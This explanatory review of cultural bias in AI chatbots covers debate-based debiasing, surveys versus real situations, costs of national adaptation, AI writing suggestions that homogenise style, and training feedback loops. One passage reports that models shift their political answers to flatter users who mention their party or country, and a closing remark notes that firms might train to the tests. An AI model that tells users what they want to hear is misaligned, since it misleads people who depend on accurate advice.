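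Eight models judged whether the answers to 100 English questions favoured a particular culture. On average, they found no bias in 47.6 per cent of GPT-4o's ordinary answers and 57.6 per cent of its answers after a debate. When judges with their own cultural identities voted on each answer, the figures were 69 and 86 per cent. Ties counted as "no bias", which probably raised both figures.

The eight judges' ratings differed so much that the size of the improvement is very uncertain. GPT-4o, judging its own answers, rated 60 per cent of the ordinary ones unbiased and 94 per cent of those from debates. By DeepSeek-R1's ratings, the unbiased share fell from 30 per cent before the debate to 21 per cent after. The Chinese model GLM4 rated 99 per cent of both sets unbiased. The researchers ran the experiment only once.

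More debate did not always help. One judge rated 53 per cent of answers unbiased after one round, 80 per cent after two and 64 per cent after three. Two rounds also take a lot of computation, because the model has to write eleven texts to produce one answer.

Without a debate, asking in Chinese mostly shifted the lean from the West to East Asia. Between 38 and 48 per cent of answers favoured East Asia, while 8 to 14 per cent still favoured the West. The debate reduced the East Asian share to about 20 per cent.

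The standard in this study is even treatment of cultures, which users don't always want. Someone in Amman who asks what to cook for guests may prefer a good recipe for mansaf to suggestions from five cuisines. Tan and colleagues accept that neutrality isn't best for every task.

### Asking people about real situations

Retraining on surveys assumes that survey answers show what people want in real situations. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, tested this assumption with Re³Culture, a dataset they released in October 2026. It records the judgements of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants chose situations they considered realistic and important in their culture, ranked the values at stake and wrote the response they thought right. They did this once from their own point of view and once according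 to what they believed their community expected.

Participants' answers to a standard values questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first in a real situation only about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their priorities changed with the subject. They gave conformity more weight than independence on questions of law and justice, but less on choices about their own lives.

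If that is right, a chatbot could match a country's survey answers perfectly and still give advice that people there would reject. The true link may be somewhat stronger than the 53 per cent figure, because a language model sorted the participants' own descriptions of their values into the questionnaire's categories, and its mistakes would bring the result closer to chance.

Developers could instead collect preferences between chatbots' answers from people in many countries. PRISM, one such dataset, covers 1,500 people from 75 countries. Yao and colleagues examined the comments in which participants explained their choices in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Helpfulness was mentioned in 55.7 per cent of the comments, accuracy in 29.5 per cent, and agreement with the answer's values in only 11.4 per cent. Even when the two answers differed most in their values, that last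 share was only 10.4 per cent.

People don't always state their real reasons, so values may have influenced their choices more than they said. Still, a reward model trained on such choices would probably learn much more about helpfulness than about culture. What it learns also depends on which answers people are given to compare. When Zhang and colleagues collected almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries, they had models write answers that expressed different values so that raters could choose between them.

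The public can also help write a model's principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model to follow them. Huang and colleagues, cited by Czolgowski and Iyasele, found that this reduced bias on a test of nine kinds of social stereotype without harming the model's general knowledge. But the test measured stereotypes rather than cultural values, and only Americans took part. If people in Jordan also wrote principles, the company would have to decide which to follow where the two sets conflicted.

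### The costs of adapting to a country

A user's country is a weak guide to their values. In Re³Culture, demographic groups within a country differed almost as much as the countries did, with average gaps of 0.306 and 0.354 on the same scale. Czolgowski and Iyasele also cite Hu and Collier's finding that traits such as age, gender and education explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in people's answers on most subjective tasks. If a chatbot infers values from country, a secular woman in Amman who mentions Jordan while asking about a visa could get more religious advice for the rest of the conversation.

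Models make this problem worse because they simulate too little disagreement. When Yao and colleagues had models answer as members of the four cultures, the answers varied less than real people's. They matched adults under 45 better than older adults and, in Singapore, matched Chinese, Indian and Malay residents better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. The answers were also closer to what people thought their community expected than to what they wanted for themselves, so cultural prompting may give users the views they think their community holds instead of their own.

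Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Bielik on only the most common answer from each group. If 40 per cent of a group gives that answer and the rest are split among several others, training on it alone teaches the model to leave out the answers that most of the group gave.

A model that adapts to users can also tell them what they want to hear. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models changed their political answers when users mentioned their party, and models can do much the same when users mention their country. The difference between respect and flattery matters most when someone is wrong about a fact, as with the family that denied anxiety was a real problem.

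### Scarce text and unequal markets

Some remedies fail because models have too little text to learn from. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who traced the origins of more than 1,800 training datasets. The vast majority came from Europe and North America, followed by East Asia. Creators in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2 per cent. Plum and colleagues add that the little text available in smaller languages is mostly written in prestigious varieties. A model may therefore learn how officials write in a language but not how a mother and daughter talk. Plum and colleagues think broader data would help but not be enough.

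Asking people directly is much cheaper than creating a national literature. Yao and colleagues recruited a little over 150 people per culture. Covering 100 countries at that scale would take about 15,000 participants, which a large AI company could easily afford. The data would include few people from minorities within each country, but it would be far better than what most countries have now.

Companies also have to expect some return from adapting a chatbot. As an invented example, suppose that adapting one to a country costs $1 million and persuades an extra 1 per cent of subscribers there to stay for a year, at $20 a month. The company recovers its money only if it has more than about 417,000 subscribers there, which is why it might adapt its product for Germany before Ghana. None of the studies of remedies measured what adaptation earns or how many customers leave without it.

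Companies may not notice the problem, because people use even tools that suit them badly. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short English texts about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking for leave. About half of them got suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. For food, the first suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and for festivals it was always Christmas.

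Yet Indians accepted 25 per cent of the suggestions and Americans 19 per cent, and suggestions helped Indians finish 35 per cent faster, compared with 30 per cent for Americans. But Indians had to correct suggestions in more of their texts, and each suggestion they accepted saved them less time. A company that looked only at acceptance rates and overall speed might wrongly conclude that its product suited India particularly well. Indians also couldn't use cultural prompting, because this kind of tool has nowhere to type an instruction.

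Governments can pay for models that the market would not. Tao and colleagues mention a Swedish version of GPT from AI Sweden, the country's national AI centre, and a Japanese government project to build a Japanese ChatGPT. But the countries that can most easily afford this are not always those that need it most. GPT-3.5 Turbo's default answers were already closer to Sweden than to any other country, while the three countries furthest from GPT-4o were Jordan, Libya and Ghana. A national model may not have national values either, as the Indian models showed. A government that pays for a chatbot may also want to influence what it says about the government.

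### When AI-assisted writing becomes training text

Chatbots could also keep the skew in place by changing how people write. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, a simple program could tell from the emails whether the writer was Indian or American 83 per cent of the time when people wrote alone. When they had AI suggestions, it was right 60 per cent of the time, little better than the 55 per cent it would get by always naming the larger group. Suggestions made Indians' texts more like Americans' unaided writing, and the reverse effect was about half as large. Indians who wrote about Diwali without help described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while those with suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

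AI drafts can also pull Western writers away from their usual style. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), 86 Japanese and 89 American workers wrote to a supervisor in their own language. Each person wrote one email alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. Both groups moved towards the draft's style, as measured by features such as apologies and polite forms of request. Japanese participants moved furthest with the direct draft and Americans with the apologetic one.

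Part of that difference is arithmetic, because if everyone copies the same share of a draft, those whose own style is furthest from it will change most. Sakai and colleagues also chose drafts with the greatest possible contrast. When they asked three leading models for drafts, the Japanese ones were much more indirect than the English ones, so a Japanese worker would usually get a more suitable draft than the direct one in the experiment.

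Research papers may be changing in a similar way. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that having a model rewrite research abstracts weakened the signs of their authors' native languages. The drop was larger than the difference between abstracts written before and after chatbots became common. But the model rewrote every abstract, and few authors would have theirs rewritten, so the result is an upper limit on the effect of real use.

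Developers will train later models on some of the text that chatbots write. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) explains when this would strengthen a skew. For example, a collection of photographs might show women who could be either doctors or nurses, with two thirds of them labelled "nurse". A program that always chooses the likelier label will label them all "nurse", and the next program trained on those labels will be more skewed. If the first program instead labels two thirds of them "nurse", the skew stays the same.

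They prove that the lean in a model's answers can never exceed the original one by more than

δ × (*m* + *k*) / *m*.

Here *m* is the number of new examples from people in each round, *k* is the number from the model, and δ is the most that one round of training can exaggerate the lean in its data. If people and the model each supply half of the new examples, the limit is 2δ. If the model supplies nine tenths, the limit is 10δ.

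Including human writing in the training text can also reduce a model's skew. Hardt (2026), *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes repeated retraining in which a fraction λ of each round's text comes from the latest model and the rest from people. If each new model reproduces its training text exactly, the gap between the model and human writing shrinks to λ times its previous size in every round. Suppose 80 per cent of a model's answers express a Western view, compared with 60 per cent of human writing, and nine tenths of each round's text comes from the model. After ten rounds, the gap falls from 20 points to 7. Without any human text, the model stays at 80 per cent.

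In Hardt's calculation, the model returns to the lean of human writing, which is itself skewed towards people who write a lot online. The calculation assumes that chatbots express each view as often as it appears in their training text, but preference training can turn a modest majority into near-uniform answers. If half the new text comes from people, 60 per cent of whom express a view, and half from a chatbot that always expresses it, that view's share of the training text settles at 80 per cent. Hardt also assumes that the human part of the text does not change, but the experiments on email suggest that it might.

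Experiments on repeated training have produced mixed results. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeatedly training a model on its own text usually did not strengthen its traits, and that the exceptions mostly disappeared when the researchers changed the random seed. But a trait could easily grow if a company kept updating a model on user feedback that rewarded that trait. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which political bias grew over repeated rounds, even when the researchers prevented the general loss of quality that such training can cause. Training a model mostly on feedback from users in rich countries might therefore strengthen a Western skew, though these studies did not test cultural values.

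### In practice and given the incentives

A large skew towards one culture is not inevitable. Naming the country in the prompt removed most of GPT-4o's distance from Jordan on the cultural map. But with present methods, some skew seems inevitable in any chatbot that serves the whole world, because no single default could match every country. Attempts to correct the skew can also increase it. This kind of cultural prompting made GPT-4o's answers worse for more than a quarter of countries, and fine-tuning Bielik on data from Americans made it worse at representing Chinese people. Nobody has shown that people find a chatbot's advice more suitable when its survey answers better match their culture.

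The claim that incentives make the skew inevitable is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Companies can cheaply reduce the skew for particular countries, but the countries furthest from the default tend to have fewer paying customers. Incentives can change, though. American developers began publishing tests of political bias when politicians and customers complained, and a large government that bought chatbots could demand similar tests of cultural fit. Companies might then train for the tests, so the tests would have to cover advice as well as survey questions. The claim about incentives would be wrong if companies reduced the skew for countries such as Ghana without a law, a subsidy or many new subscribers to motivate them.
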